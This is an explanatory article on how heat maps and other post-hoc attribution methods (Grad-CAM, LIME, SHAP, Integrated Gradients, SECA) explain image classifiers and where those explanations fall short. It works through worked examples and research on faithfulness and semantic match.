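# What heat maps and other visual explanations of image classifiers mean

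## What a heat map shows and what it leaves unsaid

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings using labelled examples, but nobody can tell from the settings why an image got a particular score. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a classifier's output after the fact. These methods most often produce a heat map, an image-sized array of scores showing how much each region counted towards one output. Papers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. An attribution method is a procedure that computes such scores for one image and one output. A heat map laid over a photograph in colour shows where the evidence was, but the viewer usually has to interpret what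 it was (a colour, a texture, a shape, a whole object).

Heat maps of this kind are post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model without changing it. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from self-interpretable models, which have the explanation built in. They also distinguish localization interpretability, which breaks an image into regions, from semantic interpretability, which breaks a prediction into concepts. Most of the trouble with heat maps comes from reading the highlighted regions as if they showed the concepts behind the prediction.

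### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe how a convolutional network, for years the standard kind of image classifier, turns this grid into a class. Their network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and slides 96 filters across it, each 7 pixels square. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its own stored numbers and adds up the results. The network sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and evens out the contrast, which produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. Each later convolutional layer slides its own filters over the maps from the layer before. The last layers combine the final maps into one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities.

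An inner layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. A channel is one feature detector in a layer. It produces a small map of activations for each image, with high numbers where it detects its pattern and zeros elsewhere.

The labels used to train an image classifier don't specify what each channel should detect. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network on 1.3 million images, each labelled with one of a thousand classes, and then examined what its channels responded to. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in the fifth. Some channels were hard to interpret. The image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel appeared to have little in common, until projecting the activations back onto the pixels highlighted the grass behind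 the objects.

### Ways of computing a heat map

The simplest way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it. In their occlusion method, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the photograph also contained a ball.

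*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides many regions of a picture at once. LIME divides the picture into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. Each patch's score is its weight in that formula.

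SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features of an input one at a time, notes how far each addition moves the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that SHAP, LIME and several other methods share a single form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

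Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the credit that the feature receives.

Other methods use the network's derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes a gradient map by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values and keeping the largest magnitude of the three. A pixel gets a high value on the map if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot.

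The gradient can miss things that plainly matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual input $x$:

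$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the integral is ½ and the input's score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through the network. At each step, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays constant down to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive score as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. A human expert then judges from the heat map whether the decision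 was valid.

Grad-CAM deserves more room, because it is among the most popular of these methods and its arithmetic is easy to follow. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work from the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. Let $A^k$ be the map of channel $k$ in that layer, with $Z$ cells, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before its conversion to a probability. Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight, the average over all cells of the derivative of the class score:

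$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the channel maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero (the function ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Setting negative values to zero keeps only the evidence for the class. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph.

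### The missing step

These methods disagree with each other a good deal. In their survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
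- what reference the method compares the input with
- along what path it moves from reference to input
- which altered copies count as neighbours of the input
- what quantity it passes back through the network

They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heat map should state them.

None of the five choices concerns what a feature is. A researcher could fill in the whole checklist and still not know whether the classifier had responded to redness or to roundness. The operations of covering, differentiating, averaging and sharing out assign real numbers to places, and the calculation never includes a word such as "grey" or "square". Sarpong and Commey therefore treat methods that use concepts as a separate research programme.

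A small example makes the gap concrete. Suppose that the last convolutional layer of a classifier has two channels, one responding to grey surfaces and the other to square outlines. The picture shows a grey box on a white table. The box is both grey and square, so the two channels produce the same 2 by 2 map:

$$A^1 = A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the score for the class "box" be $w_1$ times the sum of the first map plus $w_2$ times the sum of the second. One model has the weights (1, 0) and relies on grey alone, while another has (0, 1) and relies on outlines alone. Both give the picture a score of 3. The derivative of the score with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is $w_k$, so Grad-CAM's weights are the model's own weights, as Selvaraju and colleagues show for networks of this build. The heat map is $1 \cdot A^1 + 0 \cdot A^2$ for the grey model and $0 \cdot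 A^1 + 1 \cdot A^2$ for the outline model, and both maps consist of the same four numbers.

Any pair of weights that sums to 1 gives this heat map. The table adds two more models with such weights and shows how all four would respond to a red box, which activates only the outline channel, and a round grey pebble, which activates only the grey channel (assuming the same activation map each time).

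| Weights (grey, outline) | Heat map for the grey box | Score, grey box | Score, red box | Score, grey pebble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 2 / 0 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 2 / 0 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 2 / 0 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, −2) | 0 2 / 0 1 | 3 | −6 | 9 |

The model in the last row treats a square outline as evidence against "box", and its heat map is still indistinguishable from the others.

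Summing over $k$ discards the information. An analyst who kept the weights separate could tell the models apart, but would learn only that channel 1 mattered and channel 2 did not, and would still have to find out what channel 1 responds to.

The example is contrived, since real channels seldom coincide so exactly. A method that works pixel by pixel might also highlight the edges of the box for the outline model and its faces for the grey one. Selvaraju and colleagues make a similar point about a finer-grained version of Grad-CAM, which highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes of a tiger cat. Finer maps narrow the possibilities, but a bright edge around a grey box on a white table would fit a model that detects squares and one that detects the contrast between grey and white equally well, so the reader still has to choose between them.

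### Where and what

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, say that a heat map shows "where" the important features are but not "what" they are. Their main example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour, shape or both mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. They add that heat maps for bird classifiers almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so the map for a flicker does little to explain why the answer was "flicker". In another example, a network estimates people's ages, and the heat maps for three different faces all highlight the eye region. Closer analysis suggested that the relevant features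 were large irises and round eyes for ages 3 to 7, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for over 60.

Their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation, passes relevance back through one chosen channel at a time, producing a separate heat map for each channel. With each map, they show other pictures in which the same channel mattered most to a prediction. For the flicker, they found channels that they named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", with the dotted texture mattering most. They say the names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the sample pictures. So even with a method built to answer the "what" question, a person still has to name the concepts, though with far more evidence.

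"What the explanation means" can refer to three different things here, and arguments about heat maps often slide between them.

Anyone can list what a highlighted region contains without knowing anything about the network. If the region is the head of a flicker, a type of woodpecker, it contains an eye, a stripe, some plumage and the outline of a skull.

A heat map also doesn't show which feature the model computed in a region, and that feature may not match any object there. The "black eyes" channel also fits pictures of cats and dogs. The "red spot" channel contributed at a streak of red in the flicker's tail, so it isn't a detector of head stripes. The most active feature isn't always the one that matters, either. Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest channel for a photograph of a car responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel harmed the classification most.

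A reader might conclude from a heat map that the model identifies flickers by the red stripe on the head. This is a claim about how the model behaves on other pictures too, and it may be false even if the heat map is flawless. Researchers can test semantic match, the agreement between such a conclusion and the cases in which the model produces that explanation.

### What counts as a concept

Readers mostly state their conclusions in terms of concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists three senses of the word: a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision, a notion that natural language can describe, and a meaningful region of an image. Here, a concept is a visual property that a person can recognise and name, such as stripes, grey or pointed ears. This is close to the second sense,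 which the paper reports as the most common. A property can be a concept in this sense whether or not the model uses it.

By this definition, many concepts have no particular location in an image. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes scene attributes such as "sunny" and image qualities such as contrast, as well as objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem for LIME, using the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because the sepia tone covers the whole image, no selection of superpixels can express it.

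Channels and nameable properties also don't necessarily match one to one. Many researchers therefore look for a concept in a direction across a layer's activations, called a concept vector, instead of in a single channel.

### Faithfulness

Most work on the quality of heat maps concerns faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Even when a heat map is faithful, its meaning can still be unclear.

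An older test checked whether the heat map fell inside a box a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that this measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate heat map highlights the road and so scores badly on the box test. The paper proposes two tests that need no human judgement. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their heat-map score, highest first, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a degraded image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

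Both tests depend on how one removes pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that revealing an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier report a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, but used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more diffuse ones. Sundararajan and colleagues had a more basic worry. When altering an image lowers the score, the cause may be the explanation, the model, or the strangeness of the altered image, and they found no empirical test that could distinguish these causes.

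Heat maps can be badly unfaithful to the network they explain. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) trained a network with certain weights fixed at zero so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, a dead zone covering 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures. They made two sets of test images, each image with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the dead zone. A faithful map would leave the dead zone blank. Measured as a ratio of magnitudes, the dead zone held 22.7% and 21.6% of the Grad-CAM map in the two sets, and 51.7% and 55.8% of the map from EigenCAM, a related method. The error arises because Grad-CAM applies a single weight to the whole of each channel's map, including parts that later layers do not use. HiResCAM, a variant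 without this single weight, scored zero on both sets.

A heat map can be wrong about which part of an image a classifier used, and that is worth fixing, but even a correct map doesn't show what the classifier detected there. In the deletion test on the grey box, blanking the highest-scoring cell lowers the score from 3 to 1, and blanking the next lowers it to 0. All four models in the table give exactly this curve, because covering part of the box removes its greyness and its outline together. HiResCAM would not separate them either, since the derivative in this example is the same in every cell of a channel. The heat map is faithful, yet a reader who concludes from it that the model "detects grey things" will be right about one model and wrong about another.

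### Three questions

Readers can ask three questions about any visual explanation. Does the method itself analyse what its explanation means? What would such an analysis require? Can a person use the explanation to correct the concept the model has learned?

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in testing. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype.

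The researchers inferred from the heat map that the network was relying on gender. Two facts that Grad-CAM did not supply make this interpretation credible: the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and 78% of the doctors in the search results were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. To correct the network, the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, kept the number per class the same, and trained it again, without using the heat map in any of these steps. The network then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The gain is consistent with their interpretation, but it cannot show whether the network had been relying on long hair, make-up or the absence of a beard, all of which lie in the region that Grad-CAM highlighted.

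## Testing a reading of a heat map on pictures of coloured rectangles

A heat map can be persuasive without explaining much. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, and both highlight the snout and a paw. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network recognises dogs by their faces, but the flute map would also support the idea that it recognises flutes by dogs' faces.

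Rudin expects this to happen often, because heat maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture has the same edges whichever class the map is for. Researchers often demonstrate a method with only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. That map could look just as convincing if the network got every picture wrong.

Maps for different classes sometimes differ. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a network to recognise a given class. In a photograph of a sundae, it selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle on top for "chocolate sauce". But this photograph contains both foods, in separate places, unlike the dog photograph, which contains no flute.

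Rudin argues that no explanation computed afterwards, heat map or otherwise, can agree with the network everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the network unnecessary. She therefore wants models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, such as in medicine and criminal justice. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions of this kind if an interpretable model performs equally well. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used by US courts that has more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the case, adding that explanations lend authority to black boxes when people could be looking for models they understand.

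Interpretability is harder to define for pictures, but Rudin thinks designers can build some of it into a classifier without losing accuracy. For instance, the classifier in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) has a built-in layer that scores named concepts for each segment of a picture. Not everyone accepts her conclusion. According to *No silver bullet*, an explanation that people read off a decision tree by eye can include many redundant features, so even interpretable models need computed explanations. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable models in medicine, considers the hardest case for them, in which a model with five well-understood variables detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one detects 85%. Its first answer is that such gaps often come from too little investment in the interpretable model.

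### A match in both directions

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, reply that the critics of post-hoc explanation reject too much. They agree that nobody should interpret the dog heat map by eye, but they think a heat map can be usable once somebody has tested the reading of it.

Their central idea is a diagram with two routes from a situation to a human concept. On one route, a person looks at the situation and decides whether a concept, such as "dog's head", applies. On the other, the network and the attribution method turn the situation into an array of numbers, which somebody then translates into a concept. There is a semantic match if both routes lead to the same concept. The translation fails if a heat map seems to mean "dog's head" but a quite different input produces the same map. Rudin's example fits this pattern if a situation consists of a picture and a predicted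 class, because the map that seemed to mean "dog's head" also appears for the class "flute".

To test a reading, which they call θ, of an explanation $e$, Cinà and colleagues ask two things:

- Does every case that produces an explanation similar to $e$ also fit θ?
- Does every case that fits θ produce an explanation similar to $e$?

If a network classifies a picture as "dog" and the reader thinks the heat map highlights the tail, the reader would test this by collecting pictures with similar maps and checking whether those maps highlight tails. The reader would then collect pictures of animals with tails and check whether their maps are similar. A panther with a highlighted tail supports the reading, since a tail can be evidence for more than one class.

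Both checks are needed. A network that responds only to brown tails would pass the first and fail the second, while one that gives the same map to tails and ropes would fail the first and pass the second. The recipe doesn't define "similar", which is a serious gap for pictures. If two dogs have their tails in opposite corners of their pictures, the resulting arrays will have hardly any high values in the same cells.

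Cinà and colleagues see no need for such a test when the inputs are single entries in a table of patient data. If an attribution method credits a patient's risk score mainly to systolic blood pressure, that credit refers only to systolic blood pressure. A doctor can interpret a value of 180 without knowing the patient's other figures. Cinà and colleagues call a single input like this a low-level feature. A pixel is also a low-level feature, but its colour value means nothing on its own. Only patterns across many pixels, such as a dog's head, have meaning, and they call these high-level features. Tables can also contain high-level features, such as a combination of two laboratory values that indicates kidney damage. In the preprint of the paper, they place text and time series between tables and images.

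The distinction answers only part of Rudin's case, because an explanation in terms of well-defined features can still be wrong. In one of her examples, which uses tabular data, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The variable "race" had a clear meaning, but Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Cinà and colleagues accept that a semantic match doesn't help if the explanation misrepresents the model.

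### If A, then B

A follow-up paper, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023), turns the recipe into a calculation. Its opening example is a doctor who uses a network to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The heat maps highlight fat in the liver, and the doctor, who knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition, assumes that the network has learned to detect it. As a safeguard, Cinà and colleagues want users to state their reading of a heat map as a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B". A defines the cases to which the hypothesis applies, and B specifies what the explanations for those cases should look like.

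Their example is a network that sorts road pictures into safe and dangerous situations. The hypothesis is that when a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the network gives the crossing considerable importance. If somebody has drawn boxes around all the pedestrians and crossings, condition A requires the picture to have a box of each kind, and condition B could require the crossing's box to contain at least 80% of the heat map's total contribution.

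The simplest measure is validity, which comes from *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022). It is the probability that a case satisfies B, given that it satisfies A:

$$\mathrm{val}(\theta) = P(e \text{ satisfies } B \mid u \text{ satisfies } A)$$

Here $u$ is a case (the network, a picture and its label) and $e$ is the explanation for it. If four out of five pictures with a pedestrian and a crossing reach 80%, the estimated validity is 0.8.

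Validity treats a share of 79% as a complete failure and 80% as a complete success. Cinà and colleagues therefore add a measure of coherence. They choose a reference case $c$ that satisfies the hypothesis, measure how far each explanation is from it (counting the reference itself, at a distance of zero), and take the median:

$$\mathrm{MD}(\theta, e_c) = \mathrm{median}_i \; d(e_i, e_c)$$

For pictures, the distance $d$ is the difference between the two shares. This solves the problem of the tail being in different places in different pictures, because shares can be compared wherever the object is.

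The last measure, for discrimination, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that satisfies A but not B, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table works this out for two imaginary networks, each with five road pictures that satisfy A.

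| Crossing's share of the heat map | Validity | Reference picture | Median distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 85, 80, 75% | 0.8 | 90% | 5 points | 1 |
| 95, 90, 85, 80, 75% | 0.8 | 80% | 5 points | 0.38 |
| 100, 98, 82, 80, 5% | 0.8 | 98% | 16 points | 1 |
| 100, 98, 82, 80, 5% | 0.8 | 80% | 18 points | 1 |

Both networks have the same validity, but the first behaves much more consistently and has a lower median distance. Its AUC depends heavily on the reference picture. If the reference is the picture at 80%, the failing picture at 75% is closer to it than the successful ones at 90% and 95%. Cinà and colleagues therefore use each case that satisfies the hypothesis as the reference in turn and report the spread of results.

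The AUC also needs careful interpretation because, in the picture experiments, condition B and the distance both depend on one number, the region's share. A high AUC therefore shows that the shares on one side of the cutoff are closer to each other than to the shares on the other side. It gives no further evidence about what the network detected in the region.

### Rectangles and vehicles

For a first test on images, Cinà and colleagues used MALeViC, a collection of computer-generated pictures that each contain four to nine coloured shapes. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds a threshold that depends on the biggest and smallest shapes in the same picture:

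$$T = \mathrm{Max} - k(\mathrm{Max} - \mathrm{Min})$$

$k$ varies randomly around 0.29 from picture to picture. Suppose a picture contains a red rectangle of 800 pixels and others of 200, 1,300 and 1,400. With $k$ at 0.29, the threshold is 1,052 pixels, so the red rectangle counts as small. If the two largest rectangles shrank to 900 pixels each, the threshold would drop to 697 and the red rectangle would count as big.

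The researchers used pictures that each contained only squares and rectangles, exactly one of them red. They trained a small convolutional network on 4,800 pictures, including flipped copies, to answer whether the red shape was big or small. They gave the network only the pictures and the answers, without indicating that the red shape was the one to judge. It reached 91.5% accuracy on 200 test pictures.

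To explain the classifier's answers, the researchers computed SHAP values for the pixels, added up the absolute values inside the red shape's box, and divided by the total for the picture. One hypothesis was that the red shape's share is at least 10% when the prediction is correct. Other hypotheses were that its share is under 5%, for correct and for incorrect predictions.

All these hypotheses had a high AUC, but the informative figure is the median distance, which was typically around 6 percentage points. If a reference picture gives the red shape less than 5% and the median distance is about 6 points, at least half of the pictures give it less than about 11%. Cinà and colleagues write that the shape's contribution is limited in "all" explanations, which a median cannot establish. Still, the shape seems to contribute surprisingly little to the decisions of a network that classifies it correctly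 nine times out of ten.

They then considered the biggest and smallest shapes, which also determine the answer, and set new cutoffs of 30% and 15% for the three shapes together. The combined share tended to stay below half. They argue that the network must rely on spurious correlations, since only these three shapes should affect the classification.

That may be true, but SHAP values can't show it so directly. In the picture with rectangles of 1,300 and 1,400 pixels, hiding only the 1,300-pixel rectangle wouldn't change a perfect classifier's answer. But if the 1,400-pixel one is already hidden, the 1,300-pixel one keeps the threshold at 981, and the red shape still counts as small. Hiding both lowers the threshold to 626, which makes the red shape big. SHAP averages over all orders in which the shapes could be added, so the two rectangles get equal credit, although the 1,300-pixel one is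 neither the target nor the biggest nor the smallest. SHAP would therefore give some credit to shapes other than these three even if the classifier were perfect. A 10% cutoff also ignores area, so a red shape that covers 3% of the picture and gets 9% of the credit fails it, despite getting three times its share by area.

For a test on photographs, the researchers used VOC2006, a public collection of 5,307 images with boxes around vehicles, people and animals. They trained a network of the same design to detect whether a picture contained a vehicle, and it was right 87.6% of the time. The hypotheses were similar, with a range of cutoffs for the share inside the target's box. The median distance was about 45 points both for the hypothesis with a 90% cutoff and for the opposite hypothesis, which combined a share below 10% with a correct prediction. The typical picture therefore gave the object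 a share of roughly 45% to 55%.

Cinà and colleagues reasonably conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as it should. Their claim that "the context plays no role" doesn't follow from their numbers, since about half of the typical heat map lies outside the box. The half inside the box is stronger evidence of focus on the object when the box covers less of the picture, because a completely uniform heat map would give half of its total to a box that filled half the frame.

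The measures did detect a planted fault in an experiment with text. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions on passages that always had the answer in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread evenly. The first model's explanations consistently gave the first sentence more than half of the credit, whereas the other model's mostly gave it 10% to 20%, and the researchers could tell the two models apart by their median distances.

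### What the test takes for granted

The test requires pictures with the relevant regions already marked. The program that generated the MALeViC pictures recorded where every shape was, and VOC2006 came with bounding boxes. Most collections don't mark features like stripes or ears, and a property like "sunny" has no particular region to mark.

The results also depend on how the researcher words the hypothesis and measures distance. Cinà and colleagues show this with an artificial table of three variables. When $x_3$ was 0, a negative $x_1$ made the outcome more likely, and they tested whether the explanations then gave $x_1$ positive credit. The median distance was 0.20, which looked incoherent. It fell to 0.09 when they left out $x_2$, which was irrelevant to the hypothesis, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.92. This adjustment is sensible, but a researcher who hopes to confirm a hypothesis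 can keep adjusting until the results support it. Fixing the distance and cutoff in advance would guard against that.

The results also depend on the heat maps being faithful to the network. The experiments used only SHAP, and if its values misrepresent the network, a match between those values and a human concept does not show that the network matches the concept. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a way to modify a dataset so that researchers know which features should be credited, and reports several deficiencies in saliency maps and other common methods. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead to wrong decisions.

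Even with perfect heat maps, the test couldn't separate two concepts that share a region, like the grey surface and square outline of the box in the earlier two-channel example. Suppose the MALeViC network had put 40% of its credit on the red shape in every picture. That share wouldn't show whether the network had compared the shapes' areas, as intended, or only their heights, which often increase with area. To find out, one would have to show the network a short, wide rectangle and a tall, narrow one of equal area, and compare its answers.

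Hypotheses can also be about concepts instead of regions. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses vision-language models, which place images and texts in one space so that their similarity can be measured. Each hypothesis compares two concepts, such as "metallic" being stronger than "ears" in pictures of trucks, and the score is the proportion of pictures for which this holds. This score is close to validity and doesn't require boxes, but a user still has to list the concepts relevant to each class.

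### Asking people to label the highlights

Testing one hypothesis at a time is slow, and it only covers readings that someone has already thought of. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents SECA, a system developed at Delft University of Technology that starts with descriptions of the heat maps instead of a hypothesis. People describe what the maps highlight, and a program then searches the descriptions for patterns.

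SECA computes a heat map for each picture in a sample, using SmoothGrad, a gradient method that reduces noise. Annotators draw boxes around the highlighted things and name each one and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". The program corrects spelling, groups similar words and builds a table with one row per picture. Its columns record whether "cross", "blue" and "blue cross" appeared among the highlights. A statistical test then finds which columns are related to the network's answers.

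The strength of each relation is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For example, suppose that a network labels 100 pictures "ambulance" and 100 "van", and that the heat maps highlight a stripe in 70 of the ambulances and 20 of the vans. Cramér's V is then

$$V = \frac{70 \cdot 80 - 30 \cdot 20}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 100 \cdot 90 \cdot 110}} \approx 0.50$$

The program can also combine columns with AND and NOT. The method grew out of a master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020), in which Soilis asks, for instance, whether a network associates the combination of a white bag and long hair with the class "female". In the vehicle experiment, Balayn and colleagues found that a stripe without a flashing light was associated with "van" at 0.44, although stripes considered on their own were associated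 with ambulances.

SECA partly solves the problem of shared regions by using separate columns for things and attributes. If a collection contains red boxes and grey pebbles as well as grey boxes, a network that responds to grey should produce highlights whose descriptions share the word "grey" and little else. But if every box were grey and nothing else were, the columns for "box" and "grey" would be identical, and no statistic could tell them apart.

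To check the method against known answers, Balayn and colleagues planted shortcuts in photographs of pedestrians that a network classified as male or female. In one version, they stamped a date on the pictures of one sex and a date with the time on those of the other. The concept "hour" ranked first, with a V of 0.93. In another version, they gave the stamps different colours, and "yellow year" ranked first, with a V of 0.96. When they selected pictures so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, the list contained hair for women, and necks, cheeks and jaws for men.

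An experiment with lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish, gave less clear results. The researchers trained an existing network further on these three classes, expecting it to rely more on backgrounds, since the sharks are almost always in the sea and the lobsters on plates. They report that SECA found the background concepts only in the retrained network. But in their table, "water" has a V of 0.7 for the retrained network and about 0.6 for the original, and some form of "plate" appears in both lists, at 0.35 and 0.31.

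A high V also doesn't show that the network used a concept. Annotators describe everything in a highlighted area, including things that are merely next to the real evidence. In one version of the stamped photographs, "coat" had a significant V of 0.19 because coats were always beside the text. The researchers treat values below 0.2 as doubtful for this reason. In the main experiments, they labelled the heat maps themselves after planting the shortcuts, so the successful recoveries are somewhat less impressive than they would have been in a blind test.

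About 300 labelled pictures recovered nearly all the concepts with a V above 0.2 found in a reference set of 400, and about 100 were enough for those above 0.4. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were a cheaper source of labels. They took 28 minutes on average to label ten pictures, and three people labelled each set. In the fish experiment, their labels produced the main expected concepts, but at the finest level of detail the precision was only 0.48 and the recall 0.61, measured against the researchers' own labels. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" and "soup" where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce", and the program grouped the word "antenna", used for a lobster, with words about network infrastructure.

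People may also see different things in the same highlight. *ConEx* (2026) describes a user study that measures this. Participants look at highlighted concepts, judge whether each is recognisable and describe it briefly. If a concept is understandable, different people should describe it similarly, and their descriptions should differ from those of other concepts in the same class.

### Averaging over named parts

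Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid the labour of annotation by using a segmentation model, a program that outlines named things in a picture. For each outlined segment $i$, they average the heat map $A$ over its pixels:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y} A_{x,y}$$

The mask $M_i$ is 1 inside the segment and 0 outside, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels inside. The absolute value is taken after the scores in a segment are added up, so positive and negative scores cancel out. The results for one picture form a Segment Attribution Table, and the tables for many pictures can be combined by segment name.

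Dividing by area corrects for large regions' advantage in a test based on shares, but it can favour small ones. If a wheel of 2,000 pixels gets 20 units of credit and a badge of 100 pixels gets 2, their averages are 0.01 and 0.02 per pixel, so the badge ranks first even though it has only a tenth of the wheel's credit.

In one experiment, Hinns and Martens used 100 photographs of Chihuahuas and a common network called VGG16. They asked ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of the breed, edited the list and had the segmentation model find them. Parts of the face ranked highest, with the eyes first. The ranking partly reflects the segmentation, because a part counts as last in any picture where the segmentation model fails to find it. They therefore also report an average over only the pictures in which the part was found.

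They also trained a network on action photographs with misleading settings, such as rock walls behind climbers and water around divers. A second network had the same design but a more varied training set. For climbing, diving and fishing, the more varied training raised the importance of the segment "person" and generally lowered that of segments such as "rock" and "water". Even so, "person" came first in only one of the six rankings.

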